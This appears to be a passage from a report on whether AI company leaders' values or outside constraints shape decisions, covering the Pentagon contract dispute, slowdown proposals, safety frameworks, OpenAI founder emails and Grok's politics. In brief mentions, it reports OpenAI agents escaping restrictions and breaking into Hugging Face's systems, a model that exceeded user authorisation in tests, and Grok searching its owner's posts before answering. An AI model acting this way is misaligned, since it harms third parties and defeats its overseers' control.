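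The federal government's response was also limited. In September the White House and several technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes a separate, unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. Neither the accord nor the framework is the international effort that the employees requested.

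Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if companies agreed to slow down together, courts could treat the deal as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. This risk also helps explain why the signatories turned to the government. But executives may have other reasons to prefer a rule that applies to everyone. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

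The letter may still have mattered by showing executives how many colleagues and rivals shared their concerns. Schulman signed for roughly that reason. In September, Amodei proposed specific steps for slowing the whole industry, and by December Anthropic was applying its own limit to self-improving AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, so he might have done both without it.

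### Disputes that never become public

All of these cases became known because somebody resisted and somebody else talked about it, so they may give a misleading impression of who usually wins. Suppose a controller disagrees with staff, directors or investors 20 times. Fifteen disputes end privately, and the controller gets his way in 12 of them. The other five become public, and he loses four. Someone who reads only the news will conclude that he loses 80% of the time, although he won 13 of the 20 disputes.

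The opposite error is also possible. A founder may drop a plan because she expects her best researchers to resign over it. The staff have then decided the matter without writing a letter, and nobody outside the company hears about it. If she has hired people who share her values, there may be no dispute, and her influence will be just as hard to see.

These cases show that staff, suppliers or governments can sometimes overrule a company's leaders, but not how often they do. Shareholder votes are a more complete record because listed companies must publish the results whoever wins. But investors choose which proposals to file, and may not file those they expect a controlling shareholder to defeat. Demands made to several companies at once avoid some of this selection bias, because researchers can count the companies that quietly agreed as well as those that resisted.

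## How AI companies answered the same demand, and how their policies changed

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon to add one clause to all its contracts for AI services. The clause would let the armed forces put a company's models to "any lawful use". The companies that received this demand had very different controllers, so their answers come close to a test of whether AI companies respond alike to the same pressure.

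### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had the most at stake. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use.

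Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. By January its rules for the Pentagon's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the company would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Claude essential to national security and forcing Anthropic to supply it without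 limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### Four replies

| Company | Controller | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders and a trust | Refused "all lawful uses" unless two limits stayed |
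| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Accepted "all lawful purposes", with extra terms on surveillance and weapons |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Reportedly accepted similar wording two months later |

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the ban. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract rules out AI-directed weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI relied more on technical protection. It would keep its own safety software switched on, involve security-cleared staff, and run the models in the cloud, where they could not power a weapon cut off from the network. It also said that the contract tied the Pentagon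 to the relevant laws as they stood at the time, even if Congress later changed them.

Three days later, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about which military uses of AI were acceptable than about what would prevent the unacceptable ones. If OpenAI sincerely thought that the law and its own software were enough, the companies differed in belief. Amodei did not think so, and in an internal memo he called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to accept them, since the government had just expelled a rival from a market that OpenAI wanted to enter.

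Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording before the deadline. Musk, who controls xAI, could have refused without fear for his job, so the acceptance could mean either that he shared the Pentagon's view or that xAI was behind its rivals and wanted a large customer. Google agreed in April, according to The Information, just over a year after it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

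Three of the four companies gave similar answers even though their controllers are very different, which supports the view that constraints, rather than owners' values, explain the companies' choices. But Anthropic's refusal shows that a company in this market could refuse and survive. The others probably had some discretion too, and chose to use it differently.

Anthropic's position also differed from that of the other companies because it was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Amodei may therefore have expected the Pentagon to compromise rather than replace Claude. That would not have been a foolish expectation, given that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his negotiator Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft: "I think we are very close here."

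### What refusing cost

The contract itself was a small sacrifice, worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, as Mowshowitz reports. Revenue grew 45% in that quarter, so the contract would have mattered more in February, but it was never a large part of the business. Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was content to keep the old contract or to see it end.

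The threatened ban was much more serious. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its sales to defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If it lost $3 billion in revenue, its profit would fall by about $330 million at its third-quarter operating margin of 11%. The true figure could be higher, because the cost of training a model doesn't fall when fewer people buy it. The seven founders together held roughly 12.5% of the company in November, so their share of the $330 million would be about $41 million.

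The losses so far seem to have been smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. The Pentagon said in a public post, reported by Fortune (2026), that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude by mid-June. But Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and in late March a judge suspended the government's measures.

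### Two courts disagree about the reason for the punishment

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that it did not apply to an American company openly defending its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

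In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for turning down an essential contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that any contractor could now have to choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and being labeled a national security threat.

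On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

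How much the refusal reveals depends on which court is right. If the Washington majority is right, Anthropic suffered for keeping its two limits. If Lin is right, it suffered largely for arguing in public, and might have kept the limits with much less harm to itself by staying quiet. Amodei had published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed them with *The New York Times* in February. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity. But someone who wanted to change surveillance law would also have spoken out, since a private contract could protect Americans only from surveillance that used Claude.

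### One refusal with two different grounds

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each limit. Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, which is a statement of values. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude could not yet operate them reliably, which is a belief about the technology. Better models should eventually remove the objection to weapons but not the objection to surveillance. If Anthropic keeps the weapons limit after its own tests show that Claude is reliable enough, its objection was probably about more than reliability.

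Anthropic had a direct commercial incentive to accept the demand, but pressure from its staff may have pushed it to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and Anthropic's own researchers probably cared at least as much about the issue. A company that expected to lose several of its best researchers over it might have given up $100 million a year for purely commercial reasons. The fear of losing researchers does not as easily explain why Anthropic risked billions.

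This is among the best evidence that the values of an AI company's leaders affected its conduct. Amodei knew about the threats when he refused, and the company then promised that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. But he also thought the designation was unlawful, so he may have expected the courts to undo most of the damage. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, which suggests that it valued a continued relationship with the Pentagon more than the restrictions it dropped, but less than the two it kept.

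### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry had to improve its most advanced models more slowly. This time he was asking his competitors to act, and most of them responded warmly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collected the replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. But Mark Zuckerberg implied, according to ETV Bharat, that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

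Only two of these leaders made a matching commitment. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Such access requires a company to give up some secrecy, but not to train or release anything more slowly. The evaluators can warn and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outsiders at most AI companies cannot stop anything. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published that month, requires its models never to resist correction or shutdown, but does not affect how fast Microsoft develops them.

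Anthropic's October share filing gave little sign that the company would slow down alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, it would admit the evaluators but leave the rest until the whole industry acted. In the filing, Anthropic also presented AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business plan, and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. By December, however, the company was reportedly applying its own limit to self-improving AI. OpenAI paused training in the summer and again in September, but both times after its own agents had escaped their restrictions.

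A controller can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose slowing alone would reduce a company's profit by 10 points and, in its controller's opinion, make the world safer by 1 point, because rivals would carry on. Slowing together would reduce each company's profit by 3 points and make the world safer by 8. A controller who gave safety the same weight as profit would refuse to slow alone but agree to slow together.

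But a controller who cared only about money could make the same speech. The leading company might want everyone to stop while it was ahead, and a company that had fallen behind might want time to catch up. The controller also gives up nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown that never happens, and Amodei himself thought the more ambitious global agreements were unlikely. The money companies have already committed makes a slowdown even less likely. Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite.

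The warm replies are therefore weak evidence of anyone's values. Founder control does not explain them either, since they came from both Musk, who controls his company, and Altman, who does not control his. The strongest evidence would come from a company that slowed down and stayed slow while its competitors did not.

### Do safety policies follow control?

Many AI companies publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

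Stelling and most of her colleagues worked at the research group SaferAI, which had published an earlier rating in July 2025. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two companies without a dominant founder shareholder scored higher than the three whose founders hold most of the votes.

That pattern could mislead. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit to make AI safe and beneficial, so the companies' shared history explains their two high scores at least as well as their voting arrangements do. Scores on one of the later criteria also match control poorly. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25%, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, scored zero. With so few companies, one new policy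 document could reverse the ranking.

The scores also measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. Still, they are useful evidence of how much choice companies have. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company in the industry already follows each of those practices, so competition doesn't obviously prevent the others from adopting them. The leaders of those other companies either have not made the practices a priority or overestimate their drawbacks.

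Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Several judged the risks they took against what competitors were doing, and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards.

### Meta closes its models and opens one again

Zuckerberg has controlled Meta throughout its work on AI, so a change in control cannot explain a change in its policy. For several years Meta let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which it kept closed. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to such open models, according to the Hindustan Times.

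If Zuckerberg valued openness for its own sake, he did not value it enough to give away Muse Spark. His choice, like that of Becker's employer, sets an upper limit on how strong that conviction could be. He may instead have seen openness as a strategy. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it can afford to give away a product that its rivals sell, and it benefits if outside programmers improve its tools. That reasoning is weaker for an expensive new model that Meta might charge for.

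Commercial pressure grew over the same period, because investors would want some return on Meta's heavy spending on data centres. Muse Spark was also the first model Meta released under Alexandr Wang, its new head of AI. The policy change may have been partly his decision, although Zuckerberg had put him in charge.

After the August release, it seems unlikely that Meta has given up openness entirely. Meta may have kept one model closed and opened another because the closed one was more dangerous, or because it thought people would pay for the closed one. The sequence fits a controller who decides case by case, with profit and competition in mind, better than one who follows a principle about openness. It also suggests that a founder's past enthusiasm is not a reliable guide to what his company will do, even if his voting control is secure.

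### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy also changed while its leaders stayed the same. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. Semafor and the AI newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

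Anthropic can defend the new condition on its own principles. If a less careful competitor will build the same system a few months later, a pause would do little to protect the public, and Anthropic would lose its influence. Hart and Zingales's founder reached a similar conclusion when her rival was ready to take over the whole market. On this reading, the founders kept the same values but became more pessimistic about what their rivals would do.

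Commercial pressure explains the change just as simply. A promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model is ready before its safeguards are. As that moment approaches, keeping the promise becomes expensive, and a company with huge computing bills has a strong reason to withdraw it. Anthropic later warned investors that it would lose to rivals without AI that builds AI, which suggests that it felt this pressure strongly.

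Both explanations predict that Anthropic will keep developing AI while a rival is close behind. If it ever gains a clear lead, it should be willing to pause if it dropped the pledge only because pausing alone was futile, whereas it would find another reason to continue if it dropped the pledge for money. Until then, the change mainly shows that the founders' support for a written commitment was not enough to keep it in place under competition.

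That week, Anthropic defied the government over surveillance and weapons but gave way to competitive pressure over pausing. Differences in risk and benefit may explain why. Refusing the Pentagon risked a few billion dollars of revenue, but Anthropic sold mostly to other customers. With a long pause, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers. The refusal also kept Claude out of uses Anthropic opposed, even if another company supplied them instead, whereas a pause would have achieved little unless other companies joined it.

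### Two models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Amodei later called the decision to hold Claude back a one-off.

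Anthropic may have lost the lead in consumer chatbots because of the delay, which would make it one of the industry's most expensive acts of restraint, though nobody can reliably estimate the loss. The sacrifice also looks larger in hindsight than it was. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how popular such a product would be, and Anthropic was a young company without the staff or computers to serve millions of people. If its founders expected to lose only a modest head start, they knowingly gave up no more than that.

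Anthropic's leaders feared that releasing Claude would speed up a race between companies. Their fear reflected both a belief about how rivals would react and a value, concern about where the race would lead. The timing supports this explanation for the delay, since Anthropic released Claude within four months of ChatGPT's release, when holding it back could no longer prevent the race. But a company that simply wasn't ready might have followed the same schedule. Amodei described the delay as a one-off, which suggests he did not think the company had to hold back whenever it was ahead.

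In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to a Reuters report on an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. No founder had a majority of the votes at OpenAI, so a company can evidently shelve a launch without founder control.

OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion that month. If the new model would have added 5% to this, a three-month delay would cost OpenAI about $0.9 billion, and if it would have added 1%, under $0.2 billion. Both percentages are guesses, and a delay could cost far more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

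Fear of harm to the business is enough to explain the choice. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a product that exceeded its instructions in the same way could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. OpenAI was therefore like the controller in the earlier example who delays because he fears a loss. Members of Congress were already investigating the breach, and under the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general, the foundation's safety committee could have stopped the release. People at OpenAI may also have cared about preventing harm for its own sake. The decision would have been better evidence of this if the tests had revealed a danger to other people that nobody could easily have blamed on the company.

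### When caution is good for business

In several of these cases, the company might have earned back the money its choice seemed to cost. Researchers who worry about AI may accept less money to work for a careful company, or refuse to work for a careless one. Businesses may prefer a supplier whose models are less likely to leak their data or break the law. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. On this view, a controller who cared only about profit would also publish safety policies, refuse some military work and delay a risky model.

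The support that Anthropic received from employees of OpenAI and Google suggests that its refusal improved its standing among people it might want to hire, but the evidence on customers is less favourable. The inquiries that Anthropic received after the ban expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October the company warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These customers seem to have worried about the government's reaction rather than Anthropic's limits, so they might still like caution if it didn't provoke anyone.

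A company that cared only about its reputation would choose restraint that was visible but required little of it, and would avoid publicly withdrawing a promise. The promise to admit outside evaluators fits this description, but dropping the pledge to pause does not, because it made Anthropic look less careful and brought critical headlines. The share filing doesn't fit either, because by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic used it to play down its willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic had expected that willingness to raise its value, it would have had good reason to emphasise it. It evidently thought shareholders would be less receptive to caution than researchers would.

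## What leaders' writings, court records and the products show about motive

A company's decisions often fit several motives, so researchers, journalists and lawyers have also studied AI leaders' public and private writings and the political content of their products. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping claim about motive in 2024, when they argued that a shared ideology drives the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work.

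### The claim that an ideology drives the race

Gebru and Torres called this ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and Cosmists hope our descendants, biological or digital, will spread through space. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

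*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, describes three kinds of evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and links between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to eugenics through people such as the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia's guide to the paper gives more recent links. It notes that Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, is a Cosmist, that Larry Page hired the singularitarian Ray Kurzweil at Google, and that Elon Musk called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Gebru and Torres also counted tens of billions of dollars that Musk, Peter Thiel and other billionaires had given to the bundle's causes.

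They accepted that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views. Torres still called the ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. This is an unusual version of the owner-values account. If most controllers share an ideology, their companies would behave alike and replacing one controller with another would change little, as the constraint account also predicts.

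Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the people in the bundle share assumptions rather than an ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks AGI would wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Both expect AI to shape the future more than almost any other technology, but Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections. A set of ideas that leads one person to build AGI and another to oppose it can't by itself explain why a company builds it. Shared reading is no better a guide to motive, since Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have both recommended Iain M. Banks's novels about a civilisation run by benevolent machines but gave opposite replies to Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

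Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years has good reason to work on it even if she cares only about people alive today. Her work would then reflect her belief about the risk, and a critic who attributed it to her philosophy would have misread her motive.

Ordinary commercial rivalry could produce much the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the real contest is between companies based mainly in the United States, and that many people who describe it as a race against China stand to gain from investment or looser rules. People also seem to cut corners in a race without a philosophy to motivate them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified game developed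 AI less safely when they fell behind. Jaiswal does not list Zuckerberg or Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the adherents, but Meta and Microsoft have still spent enormous sums on AI.

Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies were driving the race, which assumes that some ideology was. They did not compare ideology with profit as an explanation. That comparison would require companies whose leaders have similar commercial incentives but different philosophies, or similar philosophies but different incentives.

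The thesis is more convincing about how the race began than about why it continues. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres restates it as the claim that the race emerged from the movement. In 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so its founders must have had some reason other than quick profit. A decade later, any large technology company could see a market for AI, so profit could explain why the race continues.

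### Essays that also recruit and raise money

Leaders' essays are one place to look for their motives. Sam Altman wrote in 2024 that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that such writing makes AGI look like the natural result of thousands of years of discovery, and leaves out the disputed technical decisions and vast investments that companies chose to make. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that governments get an excuse to do nothing from the idea that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will.

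Altman may well believe what he wrote, but the essay would help OpenAI even if he didn't. Engineers want to work on something historic, investors want to own part of it, and a lawmaker who thinks AGI is inevitable is less likely to try to stop it. A leader who cared only about money could have published the same essay, so it is weak evidence that Altman cares about anything else. The writings that Gebru and Torres collected have the same weakness, although some date from the 1990s, when the writers had little to sell.

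A statement is better evidence of motive when the writer could lose something by making it. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Filing the brief despite that risk is some evidence of conviction, but the expected cost was probably modest. For example, if a Musk victory would have halved the value of $2 million in equity, and the brief made that victory one percentage point more likely, then filing it cost him $10,000 on average. Former employees may also have a grievance or work for a competitor.

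### What the founders of OpenAI wrote to each other

Leaders have fewer audiences to please in private messages, and Musk's lawsuit made many of those messages public. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit that they then turned towards profit.

In the earliest messages, from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His argument combined a belief that AI was inevitable with a preference about who should be in charge of it.

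By 2017 OpenAI's problem was money. In a July 2017 email included in OpenAI's published timeline, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. Those donations add up to a little over 1% of $10 billion.

Musk and the other founders therefore discussed creating a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted to hold most of the equity, control the board initially and be chief executive, and he withheld funding while they negotiated. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent him an email titled "Honest Thoughts". According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they reminded him that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but told him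 that the negotiation had shown "that absolute control is extremely important to you".

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman expressed doubts about Altman, who also wanted to be chief executive. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Even these co-founders couldn't tell what motivated him, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from essays.

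The founders rejected Musk's terms. In early February 2018 he forwarded them an email suggesting that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called the idea exactly right. He left soon afterwards, saying Google needed a serious competitor and he would build one himself. In another email, he told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it.

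These records show that Musk wanted control, but they fit several explanations of why. He may have feared what Google would do with AGI, which is the reason he gave. He may have thought that only he could raise enough money, or have seen that Tesla would benefit. He could have held all three views at once, and each would have led him to make the same demands.

Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk's terms even though OpenAI badly needed funds. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman later testified that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". They may well have refused on principle, but they also had a self-interested reason, since accepting would have left them working for a man they didn't trust.

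The emails support the constraint account on one important point. Musk's plan, the Tesla merger and the company that OpenAI eventually created all relied on commercial money, because donations could not pay for the computers. OpenAI would probably have ended up with a large commercial business whoever had won the argument. The founders' values and ambitions had more influence on who would control that business than on whether it would exist.

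### Exhibits that each side chose

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, and passages from late 2017 became central to the case. In one, he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Swift expected the journal to cause OpenAI serious trouble (*Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, 2026). The Next Web reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited journal entries in January 2026 when she refused to dismiss the case, writing that they "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's side had picked a few unguarded lines from hundreds of pages of reflection.

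OpenAI accused Musk of quoting himself selectively too. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) compares one of his court filings with a longer record of what he said in 2017. According to the filing, he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". In the longer passage, which OpenAI itself selected, he also discussed turning the nonprofit into one of two kinds of for-profit company.

Reading both sides' exhibits doesn't correct the bias. Suppose a journal has 200 entries about the nonprofit, of which 150 are sincere, 30 are doubtful and 20 are cynical. One side exhibits ten cynical entries and the other exhibits ten sincere ones. Half of the entries the public sees are cynical, although the true share is 10%. If the journal had instead contained 150 cynical entries and 20 sincere ones, the exhibits could look the same.

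Some conclusions hold despite this problem. An authentic journal entry proves that its author had a thought, though not that he acted on it. Brockman's "morally bankrupt" line is evidence that he felt both a temptation and a scruple. Lawyers who have searched a whole journal for damaging material have probably exhibited the worst of it, so the rest is unlikely to be much worse. A document is also more credible when it embarrasses the side that publishes it. OpenAI put the "Honest Thoughts" email on its own website, even though it questions the chief executive's motives.

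The trial did not settle what anyone had intended. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, and he had three years to sue. The judge accepted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stresses that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon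 Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

An owner's influence might be easier to see in a product than in a diary. In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4, a new model from Musk's company xAI, about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It gave 64 citations, 54 of which were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

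The programmer Simon Willison bought an account to test Grok and asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The model first searched the social network X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza (Willison 2025, *Grok*). The Decoder reports that other testers found similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked for the best type of mango.

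Grok's system prompt, the written instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins, called for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not tell it to look up Musk's views. According to xAI, the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the instructions and announced that Grok had stopped the searches. In a comment accompanying the change, it wrote that the behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model too, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

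xAI's explanation is plausible. Willison asked Grok whom "you" support, and a model trained on a great deal of text about Grok will have learned who owns it. If xAI is right, Musk influenced the answers without ordering anyone to arrange it. The searches are therefore strong evidence that his opinions reached the product, but they do little to show that he wanted this. The fix doesn't reveal his wishes either. xAI had advertised Grok as truth-seeking and the searches embarrassed the company, so it had a reason to stop them whatever he wanted.

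Musk deliberately tried to make Grok a challenger to what he considers the industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to the Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press report. Days before Grok 4's launch, the chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler. An owner might accept the risk of such output because of strong political convictions, or because he saw a market among people who disliked the other chatbots.

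### Measuring the politics of language models

A model's answers may still lean towards its owner's opinions after it stops visibly searching for them. Researchers have to compare answers across many subjects to find out. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues did this for 19 models, including Grok 1.5, a much earlier version than the one that searched for Musk's posts.

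The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the United Nations' six official languages that it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They didn't ask the models for political opinions directly because small changes in wording can change the answers.

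Buyl and colleagues converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and labelled the people using 61 tags for causes they supported or opposed. They then averaged each model's ratings for each tag. If a model rated four environmentalists as neutral, positive, positive and very positive, its score for environmentalism would be (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Comparing these scores shows how models differ without anyone having to decide which model is neutral.

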